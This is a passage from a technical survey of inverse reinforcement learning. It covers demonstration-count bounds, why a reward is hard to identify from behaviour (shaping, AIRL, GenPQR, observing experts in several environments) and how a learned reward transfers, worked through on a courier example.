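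If the learner also knows the environment, it can compare each policy's return with the expert's estimated return under every candidate reward, then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. The expert's own policy falls short of the estimates by at most $\varepsilon$, so the chosen policy does too, and its true shortfall is at most $2\varepsilon$ whichever candidate is the true reward. This limits how much worse than the expert the learner can do, but it doesn't identify the reward. For example, all three of the courier's classes include a reward with no penalty on any ground, and accurate estimates of its return don't rule it out.

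The table applies the bound to the courier with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Reward class | Logarithm of size | Demonstrations, counting candidates | Demonstrations, counting corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface plus carrying | 9.6 | 665 | 324 |
| Surface by carrying | 14.4 | 904 | 393 |
| Free table | 480 | 24,164 | 7,116 |

These numbers of demonstrations are sufficient, but the last column shows that fewer are enough. A return is linear in the reward, so the estimation error is largest at a corner of the class, where every number in the reward takes its lowest or highest value. The union bound therefore has to cover only the $2^{200}$ corners of the free table instead of all $11^{200}$ candidates. The result also holds when the numbers can take any real value between those extremes, so the smaller sample is enough even for this infinite class. If the absolute weights on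 $k$ features must add up to at most 1, the class has $2k$ corners, which explains the $\ln k$ in Syed and Schapire's bound.

An error of 0.1 is large. In the six-weight class, each step earns between −5 and 5, so returns at $\gamma = 0.95$ span 200 units, leaving out deliveries. An error of 0.1 is then 20 units, as much as four steps on the worst possible grass. Getting within one unit takes 400 times as many demonstrations, or about 360,000. That factor is the same for all three classes, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

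### Covering an infinite class

Most infinite classes don't have a convenient set of corners. The usual approach is to pick a finite set of rewards so that every reward in the class is within $\rho$ of one of them at every state-action pair. The size of the smallest such set is the covering number $N_\rho(\mathcal{R})$.

Two rewards within $\rho$ of each other everywhere give any trajectory returns within $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ of each other. If the estimates are accurate to $\varepsilon$ on the finite set, they are accurate to $\varepsilon + 2\rho/(1-\gamma)$ on the whole class, and

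$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2N_\rho(\mathcal{R})/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

demonstrations are enough.

If each reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features, with weight vectors of length at most $B$ and feature vectors of length at most 1, then $\ln N_\rho$ is at most $k\ln(1+2B/\rho)$. Making $\rho$ ten times smaller raises this bound by at most $2.3k$, so the number of weights matters much more than their precision.

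Classes without a fixed number of parameters can need far more demonstrations. Suppose the reward can be any function of $k$ continuous features that doesn't change faster than a set rate. The logarithm of the covering number then grows like $(1/\rho)^k$. With ten features, halving $\rho$ multiplies this logarithm by about a thousand. When there are many features, a designer therefore needs to assume much more than that similar states have similar rewards.

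### Demonstrations and exploration in adversarial imitation

Adversarial imitation methods such as GAIL usually have to explore an unknown environment while they train the reward and the policy. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) counts demonstrations and exploration separately.

Their algorithm runs its current policy for one episode per round and adjusts the reward to favour the expert over the learner's past behaviour. It keeps every model of the environment that fits the observed transitions almost as well as the best one. It plans with the one that gives the highest return, which leads it to explore parts of the environment where it has little data.

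With returns between 0 and 1, and leaving out minor logarithmic factors, the demonstrations $n$ and exploration episodes $K$ needed for a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ are

$$n \approx \frac{\sigma_E^2\ln N(\mathcal{R})}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\ln N(\mathcal{R})}{\varepsilon}, \qquad K \approx \frac{1+\sigma^2\big(D\ln N(\mathcal{P})+\ln N(\mathcal{R})\big)}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{D\ln N(\mathcal{P})+\ln N(\mathcal{R})}{\varepsilon}.$$

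Here $N(\mathcal{R})$ and $N(\mathcal{P})$ measure the sizes of the reward class and the class of environment models, and $D$ measures how hard the environment is to explore. $\sigma_E^2$ is the largest variance of the expert's return under any candidate reward, and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of the return under any candidate reward and any policy the algorithm might try.

A more complicated city therefore requires only more exploration, while a more complicated reward class requires both more exploration and more demonstrations. The number of demonstrations also depends heavily on the variance of the courier's return. A return between 0 and 1 can have a variance of up to 0.25, but the variance is much smaller for a courier who repeats nearly the same trip every day. If neither the courier nor the city is random, the variance is zero and the number of demonstrations grows only as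 $1/\varepsilon$.

Li and colleagues compare this with copying the expert's actions, where the logarithm of the size of the policy class replaces $\ln N(\mathcal{R})$. Adversarial imitation needs fewer demonstrations when the reward class is much smaller than the policy class, and none when there is only one candidate reward. Copying has the advantage when a deterministic expert acts in a random environment. It needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ demonstrations because it only has to learn which action the expert takes, whereas the adversarial learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ to average out the randomness in where those actions lead.

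These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a richer class needs more demonstrations. Li and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of $\sigma_E^2/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations in the hardest environments, but this bound doesn't include the factor $\ln N(\mathcal{R})$. They point out that no lower bound with that factor is known, even for finite state spaces.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, get $1/\varepsilon$ for both kinds of data, even with a random expert, by changing the objective. They subtract a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on squared rewards and another penalty on policies that move away from a reference policy. The reward penalty makes the objective curve, and the curvature absorbs much of the sampling error. With the reward penalty split equally between the expert's and the learner's behaviour, $\lambda$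 small and $H$ steps per task, the number of demonstrations grows as

$$\frac{H\ln N(\mathcal{R})}{\lambda\varepsilon}.$$

However, the faster rate is guaranteed for the penalised objective, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to the ordinary shortfall. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the reward penalty can distort the objective by up to $\lambda H/2$. Keeping this distortion within $\varepsilon$ requires $\lambda$ to be at most $2\varepsilon/H$, and the number of demonstrations needed then grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ again.

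### Maximum likelihood and the min-max problem

For linear rewards there is a sharper result. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study soft-optimal experts in tasks with a fixed number of steps, and begin by comparing two ways of fitting a reward. The min-max method minimises the expert's shortfall, including the entropy bonus for the learner:

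$$L_{\text{mm}}(r) = \max_\pi\big[J_r(\pi)+\alpha H(\pi)\big] - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_t r(s^i_t,a^i_t).$$

This is the maximum-entropy problem from the linear methods, now for any reward class. Maximum likelihood instead works out the soft-optimal policy $\pi_r$ for each reward and minimises

$$L_{\text{ml}}(r) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_t\log\pi_r(a^i_t|s^i_t).$$

To relate the two, start from the formula for a soft-optimal policy. With $V$ for the soft state values,

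$$\alpha\log\pi_r(a|s) = r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\,|\,s,a\big]-V(s).$$

Adding this up along the demonstrations and rearranging gives

$$\alpha L_{\text{ml}}(r) = L_{\text{mm}}(r) + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_t\Big(V(s^i_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\,|\,s^i_t,a^i_t\big]\Big),$$

where the last sum includes a similar term for the starting state. That sum is the expert's luck, the value of the states actually reached minus the value the expert could have expected. With unlimited data the luck averages out to zero, so the two methods find the same reward. If the starting state and the transitions are deterministic, there is no luck at all, and the methods agree on every sample. In a random environment with limited data, they can disagree.

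The min-max and likelihood losses also differ in how hard they are to minimize. The min-max loss is convex in the reward, for the same reason as with linear rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a two-step task to show that the likelihood loss may not be convex. The agent starts in state $x$, where action $a$ leads to $y$ and action $b$ leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. In the second step, action $a$ earns $\theta_x$ in $x$ or $\theta_y$ in $y$, and action $b$ earns nothing. In the only demonstration, the agent takes $b$, lands in $y$ by chance, and then takes $a$. The likelihood losses below are from their paper, for $\alpha = 1$, and the min-max losses follow from the identity.

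| $(\theta_x,\theta_y)$ | Likelihood loss | Min-max loss |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.29 | 0.35 |
| (−1, 3), halfway between | 1.64 | 0.28 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.48 | 0.43 |

Of the three rewards, the one halfway between (−4, 2) and (2, 4) has the lowest likelihood but also the lowest min-max loss. A local search that maximizes likelihood could therefore start at (−4, 2) and fail to reach (2, 4), which fits better. This can't happen with the min-max loss if the class of rewards is convex.

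### The 1/n rate for linear rewards

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features. Let $\theta_*$ be the weights the min-max method would return with unlimited data, and $\hat\theta$ the weights it returns from $n$ demonstrations. Let $M$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $\theta_*$, which measures how sharply the loss rises in each direction. Let $\Sigma_E$ be the covariance matrix of the expert's feature totals. The effective dimension is $d_* = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_E M^{-1})$.

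Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and once $n$ is large enough,

$$(\hat\theta-\theta_*)^\top M(\hat\theta-\theta_*) \lesssim \frac{d_*\ln(1/\delta)}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\hat\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(\theta_*) \lesssim \frac{d_*\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha n}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor and a term that shrinks as $1/n^2$. $\mathrm{KL}(\theta)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's distribution over whole trajectories and the one that $\theta$ predicts, and it is zero if they are identical. If the expert is soft-optimal for some reward in the class and the environment is deterministic, then $d_* = \alpha k$, and the excess divergence falls as $k/n$. Earlier guarantees for the same loss fell only as $1/\sqrt n$.

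The rate is faster because the loss is nearly quadratic near its minimum. Sampling error in the feature totals is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and it adds only a small linear term to the loss. This term moves the minimum by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, which raises the loss by an amount of order $1/n$. The difficult part of the proof is showing that the curvature doesn't change too quickly as the weights move. This step uses pseudo-self-concordance, which means that the third derivative of the loss is at most a fixed multiple of the second.

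On each trip, a courier with a parcel makes a single choice between road and grass, where the road is worth $\theta$ more and $\alpha = 1$. If $\theta = 2$, the courier takes the road 88 percent of the time. After 100 trips, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.31 and the expected divergence is about 0.005. Quadrupling the data to 400 trips halves the standard error to about 0.15 and divides the expected divergence by four, to about 0.00125.

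If $\theta = 5$, the courier takes the road 99.3 percent of the time, and there is about an even chance that the first 100 trips all use it. If they do, the best-fitting weight is infinite. This is why the theorem limits the size of the weights and requires a minimum number of demonstrations, which increases as the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ shrinks. Because the error is measured using $M$, mistakes count for little in directions where changing the weights barely changes behaviour, so a small error doesn't mean that every weight is accurate. The theorem doesn't cover directions where changing the weights has no effect on behaviour.

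Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound. For any estimator and any small neighbourhood of weights, some true weights in that neighbourhood lead to a squared error of at least $c\,\alpha k/n$ with probability at least one half. The constant $c$ is about 0.00014, so the bound is of little use for estimating actual errors, but it shows that no estimator can improve on the scaling with $k$ and $1/n$. Recovering the weights of a richer linear class therefore takes more demonstrations, about twice as many for twice as many identifiable weights.

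The two bounds match only when the model of the expert is correct and the environment is deterministic. Random transitions add chance variation to the feature totals and increase $d_*$. Maximum likelihood accounts for this variation, and its effective dimension stays at $k$, but its loss may not be convex. No one yet knows whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute in random environments.

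The upper bound doesn't require the expert to be soft-optimal for any reward in the class, or to visit every state often. If the class is wrong, $\hat\theta$ still converges quickly to $\theta_*$, the best fit in the class, and the remaining divergence comes from the class itself. For the courier's four-weight class, more demonstrations would give a very precise estimate of a reward that still treats grass wrongly.

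The rate is also consistent with the $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the counting bound. For a noisy expert, the upper bound on the shortfall in return is roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence. A divergence of $k/n$ therefore gives a bound of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, and halving that bound still takes four times as many demonstrations.

### When a reward class saves demonstrations

Any class of policies can be turned into a class of rewards. For each policy $p$, set

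$$r(s,a) = \alpha\log p(a|s).$$

A reward equal to the log-probability of a policy's actions only restates that policy. Its soft state values are all zero, so the luck term vanishes even in a random environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, on any sample, min-max IRL over these rewards is the same problem as fitting the policies directly by maximum likelihood, so it can't need fewer demonstrations than ordinary copying.

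The converse also holds when all trips start in the same place and each move's outcome is deterministic. A reward table with a separate entry for each of the courier's 800 state-action pairs can reproduce any policy that gives every move a nonzero probability, so IRL with this table only fits the observed frequency of each move in each state.

So IRL saves demonstrations only when its reward class excludes most policies but includes one close to the expert's. The six-weight class does that for the courier. Its policies can be complicated, because a detour depends on the layout of the whole map, but six weights determine each one. In contrast, a policy such as "always turn left at a junction" is easy to write down, but there may be no reward based on surfaces that produces it. Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 that copying with a log-linear policy on $k$ features also has an error of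 order $k/n$, so neither method has a better rate in general. Ignoring computation, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore recommend whichever class can describe the expert with fewer parameters.

A learner that knows the environment can also check where its mistakes lead, an advantage that doesn't come from a smaller class. In some continuous control problems, the worst-case error from copying recorded data grows exponentially with the length of the task. The argument for matching estimated returns avoids this exponential growth if the true reward is in the class.

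### Older bounds on recovering a reward

Another group of papers measures something other than the number of demonstrations. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly but has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples, so its bounds count observed transitions rather than demonstrations in the usual sense. The aim is to find one state reward under which the expert is optimal in the true environment.

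Their method is a linear program based on Ng and Russell's condition. It looks for the reward with the smallest total absolute size that makes the expert's action better than every alternative by at least 1 in the estimated environment. The analysis assumes that some reward of total size 1 gives the expert a margin of at least $\beta$ in the true environment. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of samples grows as

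$$\frac{S^2\ln(SA)}{\beta^2}.$$

If $\beta$ is zero, the expert's action ties with some alternative under every suitable reward. The slightest estimation error can then make the program fail, so no finite sample is enough for a guarantee.

The full bound is larger than this formula suggests, because it also includes a factor of $1/p$ when the learner can't choose its starting state. Here $p$ is the smallest probability of reaching any given state in one step. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so $p$ is at most $1/S$, and the bound grows at least as fast as $S^3$. For 200 states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it comes to about 80 quadrillion transitions, even if the learner is equally likely to reach every state.

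Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that some problems need on the order of $S\ln S$ samples. They construct many environments that differ only slightly in what one action does, each with a reward that makes the expert optimal there and in none of the others. A learner has to tell the environments apart to pick a suitable reward. The gap between $S\ln S$ and $S^2\ln(SA)$ is large. The lower bound for the feasible set was higher, of order $S^2$, because the learner had to recover every feasible reward instead of one.

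Continuous states cannot be counted, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) describes the transitions on an interval with smooth basis functions, such as sines and cosines. If a $q\times q$ table of coefficients describes each action's transitions accurately enough, about $q^2\ln(q/\delta)$ samples are sufficient, again with the expert's policy known. The number of samples therefore depends on how smooth the environment is. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the paper's formula gives about 660,000 samples to estimate one action's coefficients for $q = 10$ and 3.1 million for $q = 20$.

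None of these results can be compared with the 665 or 24,164 demonstrations for the courier. They concern how much data it takes to learn an unknown environment, and the reward recovered is one that makes the expert optimal, which may not be the true reward.

### Neural networks and programs

For neural networks and programs, some guarantees exist, but they leave out the parts that matter most in practice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove their fast rate only for linear rewards. They also give a likelihood guarantee for classes of any shape. If the class is finite and contains a reward for which the expert is soft-optimal, the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and the learner's trajectories, another measure that is zero when they are identical, is at most

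$$\frac{4\ln(2|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}.$$

The last term is how far the returned reward's average log-likelihood falls below the highest in the class. For an infinite class, a covering number replaces $|\mathcal{R}|$.

This formula covers program rewards of a fixed maximum length, and in principle it explains how a huge class can need few demonstrations. But it requires a bound on $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, which nobody can give for an evolutionary search over programs or for ordinary training of a network. Zhou and colleagues avoid likelihoods, but their reward class has to be convex. Networks of a fixed size don't meet this condition, because representing the average of two of them generally takes a wider network.

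Counting parameters also gives poor predictions for large classes. At 16 bits per parameter and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the counting bound requires about 80 million demonstrations for the 144,000-parameter network in Google's route study and about 200 billion for the study's table of 360 million link corrections. Google had only 110 million trips, yet the table predicted routes better than the network. The penalty on the corrections must have made the effective class far smaller than the parameter count suggests, but no theorem here establishes how small. The same uncertainty applies to GRACE's success with eight trajectories.

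To measure how many more demonstrations a richer reward class needs, an experiment would have to change only the reward class. It could use the courier's grid with twenty extra properties that don't affect the true reward. The classes could be the six weights, all weighted products of up to three properties, a small network, and programs in a simple language. Each should be able to express the true reward and should read the same array of properties. Prior knowledge is harder to equalise. If a language model proposes the programs, the experimenters could give the properties meaningless names and invent the rules after the model's training ended. Or they could let the same model suggest features for the linear class and starting rewards for the network.

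The expert, the planner and the amount of exploration would also have to stay fixed. In one test, Li and colleagues trained neural networks on the same 64 demonstrations of a simulated humanoid, and their method scored 5,816 while GAIL scored 1,614. A difference that large between algorithms could easily hide the effect of the reward class.

The experimenters would then record how many demonstrations each class needs to bring the shortfall, measured by the true reward, below, say, 5 percent in nine runs out of ten, and plot this number against the logarithm of the class's size. A rising straight line would support the counting bound, and a flat one would suggest that the bound greatly overstates how many more demonstrations a larger class needs. When a run fails, they should also check whether the true reward fits the demonstrations better than the reward the algorithm returned. If it does,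 the search failed, and more demonstrations might not have helped.

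## Whether behaviour can single out a reward that works in new environments

Suppose the courier's company records so many trips that sampling error disappears, and the learner knows the probability of every move in every state. The learner can then copy the courier on the same map, but the company may want to plan for a changed map. Rawat and Rust give an example of the same problem in economics. Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data can't show what Danes would do under a lower tax. Researchers inferred car owners' preferences under the old tax and used them to compute the effects of other rates. Such a prediction needs the right reward, but many rewards fit the same behaviour.

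### Two rewards with the same optimal policy

Potential-based shaping, which adds a difference of state values to the reward, gives

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,c(s').$$

for any function $c$ of the state. Along a trajectory all the added terms cancel except $c(s_0)$, so every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount, and no policy overtakes another.

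For example, suppose there are two states, A and B, and in either one the agent chooses which state to be in next. Choosing B gives a reward of 1 and choosing A gives 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Let $c(A) = 0$ and $c(B) = 5$.

| Move | Original reward | Calculation | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 1 + 0 − 4.5 | −3.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 1 + 5 − 4.5 | 1.5 |
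| B to A | 0 | 0 + 5 − 0 | 5 |

Under the shaped reward, the best policy is still to choose B every time, even though the reward penalises going to B and rewards leaving it. Staying at B forever is worth 1.5/0.1 = 15, while leaving for A and acting optimally from there is worth 5 + 9 = 14. From A, going to B is worth 10 and waiting a step first is worth 9. Choosing B is therefore better by exactly 1 in both states, as it is under the original reward. Soft-optimal experts also behave identically under the two rewards, choosing B 73 percent of the time at $\alpha = 1$.

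Now suppose the reward for each state and action stays the same, but both actions at B lead to A. The agent's choice at B no longer affects where it goes, so it should take the larger immediate reward. That means choosing B under the original reward (1 instead of 0) but A under the shaped reward (5 instead of 1.5). Starting from A, an agent that plans with the shaped reward makes the wrong choice on every visit to B and collects a true return of 5.3 instead of 10.

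The shaped reward fails because it is stored by state and action, which builds the old transitions into its values. If the agent instead computed the shaping term from the state it actually reached, choosing B at B would now give a reward of 6 and choosing A would give 5, so the agent would still make the right choice. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping in this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

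### The policy as its own reward

With $\alpha = 1$, the reward $\log\pi(a|s)$ fits a soft-optimal expert perfectly, and so does $\log\pi$ plus any shaping term. Cao and colleagues prove that the function $c$ in that term is the expert's soft value function $v$ under the resulting reward. The policy therefore doesn't determine how much the expert expects to gain from each state. It shows which actions the expert prefers, but not how much of that preference comes from immediate reward and how much from future reward. Choosing $\log\pi$ as the reward sets $v$ to zero and attributes the whole preference to immediate reward.

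In the two-state example, $\log\pi$ is −0.31 for choosing B and −1.31 for choosing A. This equals the original reward minus 1.31, and the constant makes no difference, so $\log\pi$ would transfer perfectly if the expert had the original reward. An expert with the shaped reward would produce the same $\log\pi$, but in that case it would transfer badly. From state B in the changed environment, the first expert would choose B 73 percent of the time and the second 3 percent, yet the two experts can't be told apart from the original demonstrations.

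A class that contains $\log\pi$, such as the free table, can therefore fit the behaviour perfectly without explaining any of it. So can a network large enough to approximate $\log\pi$ closely.

### What a narrower class achieves

Rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert equally well differ only by a shaping term. The courier's six-weight class will normally contain no shaping terms except constant rewards, so knowing the policy exactly would determine the weights up to a harmless constant. However, restricting the rewards to this class gives a unique answer whether or not the class contains the true reward.

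Each of these three assumptions leaves only one reward in the two-state example, apart from a constant in the second case.

| Assumption | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B | Chance of choosing B at B after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing A pays 0 in both states | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| The reward depends only on the current state | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 50% |
| Choosing A pays 0 at A and 5 at B | 0 | −3.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 3% |

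All three rewards reproduce the expert's original behaviour exactly, so more data from the original environment can't be used to choose between them, and the prediction for the changed environment comes from the assumption.

### AIRL and rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward depends only on the current state. Their method, AIRL, learns a function with two parts,

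$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where $g$ is the reward and $h$ absorbs the shaping. Training alternates between a policy and a discriminator, as in GAIL, but the discriminator has the form $D = e^f/(e^f + \pi)$, which GRACE later borrowed. The policy maximises $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which equals $f - \log\pi$. Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so $f = \log\pi_E$. If transitions are deterministic, $\log\pi_E(a|s)$ also equals $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $V$ is the expert's soft value function. The two expressions must agree for every possible move, which forces $g = r$ and $h = V$ up to constants. The user keeps $g$ and discards $h$. Without this split, an unrestricted $f(s,a)$ would simply learn $\log\pi_E$.

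The theorem assumes a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, a soft-optimal expert, training that reaches the optimum, and a "decomposable" environment. In a decomposable environment, chains of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. A grid where every move goes to a neighbouring cell is not decomposable. If we colour the cells like a chessboard, each move changes the colour, so the courier spends every second step on white whatever it does. A bonus for white cells therefore doesn't affect its choices, but it would on a new map where the courier could stand still. If the original map has even one wall where a blocked move leaves the courier in place, black and white cells become linked and the ambiguity disappears.

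Cao and colleagues found that linking alone isn't always enough to determine the reward up to a constant. If the agent has only one action and it can lead to any state, all states are linked, but the expert makes no choices to learn from. Suppose values are assigned to states so that, in each state, all actions have the same expected next value. Cao and colleagues showed that the reward is unique up to a constant if and only if every such assignment gives all states the same value. With deterministic transitions, this condition is equivalent to linking.

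The state-only assumption can be partly checked, because a state-only reward exists only if one set of state values explains the differences between action probabilities in every state. For the courier, this gives 600 equations in 200 unknowns, which have no solution for most policies. Passing the check doesn't prove the assumption, because the two-state expert passes even if the true reward is the original one, which depends on the action.

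Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward that works under all transitions must depend only on the state. This holds for rewards that depend on the state and action, but potential-based shaping is a counterexample when the reward can also depend on the next state.

In a random environment with 16 states, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, and an agent that planned with it after the transitions changed did as well as with the true one. With a state-action reward, the agent did only slightly better than random. In a harder test, the demonstrations came from a four-legged robot, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The damaged robot learned to crawl forwards when trained on the state-only reward, and scored 130. It scored 316 when trained on the true reward, and −59 with GAIL's original policy.

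Those results support a small reward class more than a rich one, because in the continuous-control tests $g$ was linear and only $h$ was a neural network. Restricting the reward to states can also hurt imitation in the original environment. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a state-action reward. A state-only reward can't directly penalize the robot's effort.

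### Reference actions and average rewards

Economists usually fix the reward of one action instead, as in Rust's 1987 model of bus-engine replacement, which sets it to zero in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this with a method called GenPQR. The user chooses a distribution over actions $\mu(a|s)$ and a function $g(s)$, and requires

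$$\sum_a \mu(a|s)\,r(s,a) = g(s).$$

Putting all the probability on one action gives a reference-action normalisation. Spreading it equally fixes the average reward in each state.

To see why only one reward satisfies the constraint, substitute $r = \log\pi$ plus an unknown shaping term. The result is

$$c(s) = \sum_a\mu(a|s)\Big[g(s) - \log\pi(a|s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,c(s')\Big].$$

This is the ordinary equation for the value of following $\mu$ when the reward is $g - \log\pi$, and it has exactly one bounded solution. GenPQR finds this solution in two steps.

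1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithms of its probabilities as $\log\pi$.
2. Estimate the function $Q$ that satisfies $Q(s,a) = \log\pi(a|s) - g(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{a'}\mu(a'|s')\,Q(s',a')\big]$. Start from zero, compute the right-hand side for each recorded transition, fit a regression to the results, and repeat.

The reward is then $Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'}\mu(a'|s)Q(s,a') + g(s)$. Because $\mu$ is fixed, the second step evaluates one policy instead of searching for the best one, so the method avoids planning for each candidate reward.

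The simulations compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that also uses a reference action. With 200 trajectories in which the reference action was rare, the mean squared error in the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common reference action, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. In another test with 40 actions, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5, because GenPQR learns from transitions for every action. The reference action's true reward was exactly zero in these simulations, so the results measure how well each method estimates the reward when the normalisation is correct.

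One experiment estimated the normalisation from a second dataset of states and noisy rewards, without actions. These data give the average reward in each state under the expert's policy. With 5,000 trajectories in this dataset, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the reference action. This is a good solution where such data are available, but the extra information comes from the rewards, not from behaviour.

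GenPQR's error bound grows when the expert rarely takes some actions, because a small error in a tiny probability causes a large error in its logarithm. The courier who never crosses grass with a parcel is therefore a difficult case.

Which restriction is more plausible depends on the problem. The courier's penalties depend on the ground and the parcel, both part of the state, so a state-only reward is reasonable. It would be absurd to use moving north as a reference action and assume it has zero reward everywhere. For a bus company, the main cost of replacing an engine comes from the action itself, so a state-only reward would be wrong and a reference action is natural.

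### Watching the expert in more than one environment

An expert who has the same reward in two environments gives the observer two expressions for it. Write $P_i$ for averaging over next states in environment $i$, and $v_i$ for the expert's soft values there. For every state and action,

$$\log\pi_1 + v_1 - \gamma_1P_1v_1 = \log\pi_2 + v_2 - \gamma_2P_2v_2.$$

For the courier, that is 800 equations in 400 unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is unique up to a constant if the environments differ enough in their transitions or discount factors. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition that a computer can check. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank $2|S|-1$, which is 399 for the courier.

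The two-state environment and its changed version pass the check. In the changed version, both actions at B lead to A, so the expert's choices there directly show the difference in immediate reward. The log-odds of choosing B are 1 under the original reward and −3.5 under the shaped one.

Two experts in the same environment can be enough to determine the reward if their discount factors differ and the observer knows both factors. Rolland and colleagues show that this works under the same condition Cao and colleagues give for determining a state-only reward from one expert. So wherever assuming a state-only reward would be enough to determine it, observing a second expert with a different discount factor makes that assumption unnecessary.

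A deadline can also help. Cao and colleagues study tasks that end at a fixed time, with a known final payoff and a reward that doesn't change over time. If the final payoff is zero, only immediate reward matters on the last step, so the expert with the original reward chooses B 73 percent of the time, and the one with the shaped reward 3 percent. The observer needs enough demonstrations to estimate the policy separately at each time, and every state must be reachable at the last decision. The chessboard grid fails this reachability condition, because only cells of one colour are reachable at any given time.

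The rank check can pass even when the environments are too similar to be useful. If choosing B at B leads to A only 1 percent of the time in the second environment, the reward is still unique in theory. But an error of 0.05 in comparing the log-odds becomes an error of about 5.6 in the estimated value difference between A and B. This error is larger than the difference of 5 between the two candidate rewards.

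If an observer can choose the environments, a few may be enough to identify the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm that determines a reward on $d$ states to within $\varepsilon$, up to scaling and an added constant, using on the order of $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ environments. The observer must be able to set the transitions freely, which is easy in a simulator but not in a real setting such as a city.

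In some problems, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove this when the state includes something the expert can't influence, such as the weather. For example, a courier who enjoys sunshine makes the same deliveries as one who doesn't. This particular ambiguity doesn't matter for planning, so Rolland and colleagues also derive the exact condition under which every reward that fits the observed experts gives optimal behaviour in a given new environment. On a windy grid with 400 states, observing experts under four different wind distributions was enough to plan for other wind distributions, though the reward remained ambiguous.

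Limiting the reward class can remove the remaining ambiguity. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, two environments gave a rank of 552, but identifying the reward required 799. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features, the same two environments determined the weights exactly.

### How estimation errors carry over

With limited data, errors in the learned reward affect planning in the new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert in a source environment and a learner who must act in a target environment that differs in its transitions, discount factor or entropy weight. The learner has a record of transitions from both environments, and a normalisation like GenPQR's determines which reward to transfer.

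Hao and colleagues solve the equations for the source and target environments together. If the reward were estimated first and then used for planning, any remaining error in solving the source equation would go directly into the target reward. Their method minimises over value functions and maximises over test functions, which give more weight to states and actions where the equations fail. The joint solution cancels the leftover fitting error to first order, but errors in the estimated source transitions still carry over.

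Their guarantee covers finite classes that contain the true value functions, and its main version assumes that the learner knows the source expert's policy. The bound on the squared error in action values falls as $1/\sqrt n$ when the data from both environments grow together. The bound on the loss in return is proportional to the unsquared error, so it falls only as $n^{-1/4}$, and halving it requires sixteen times as much data.

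In a simulator of sepsis treatment, with 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, the joint method reduced the squared error in estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. But the loss from the resulting treatment policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

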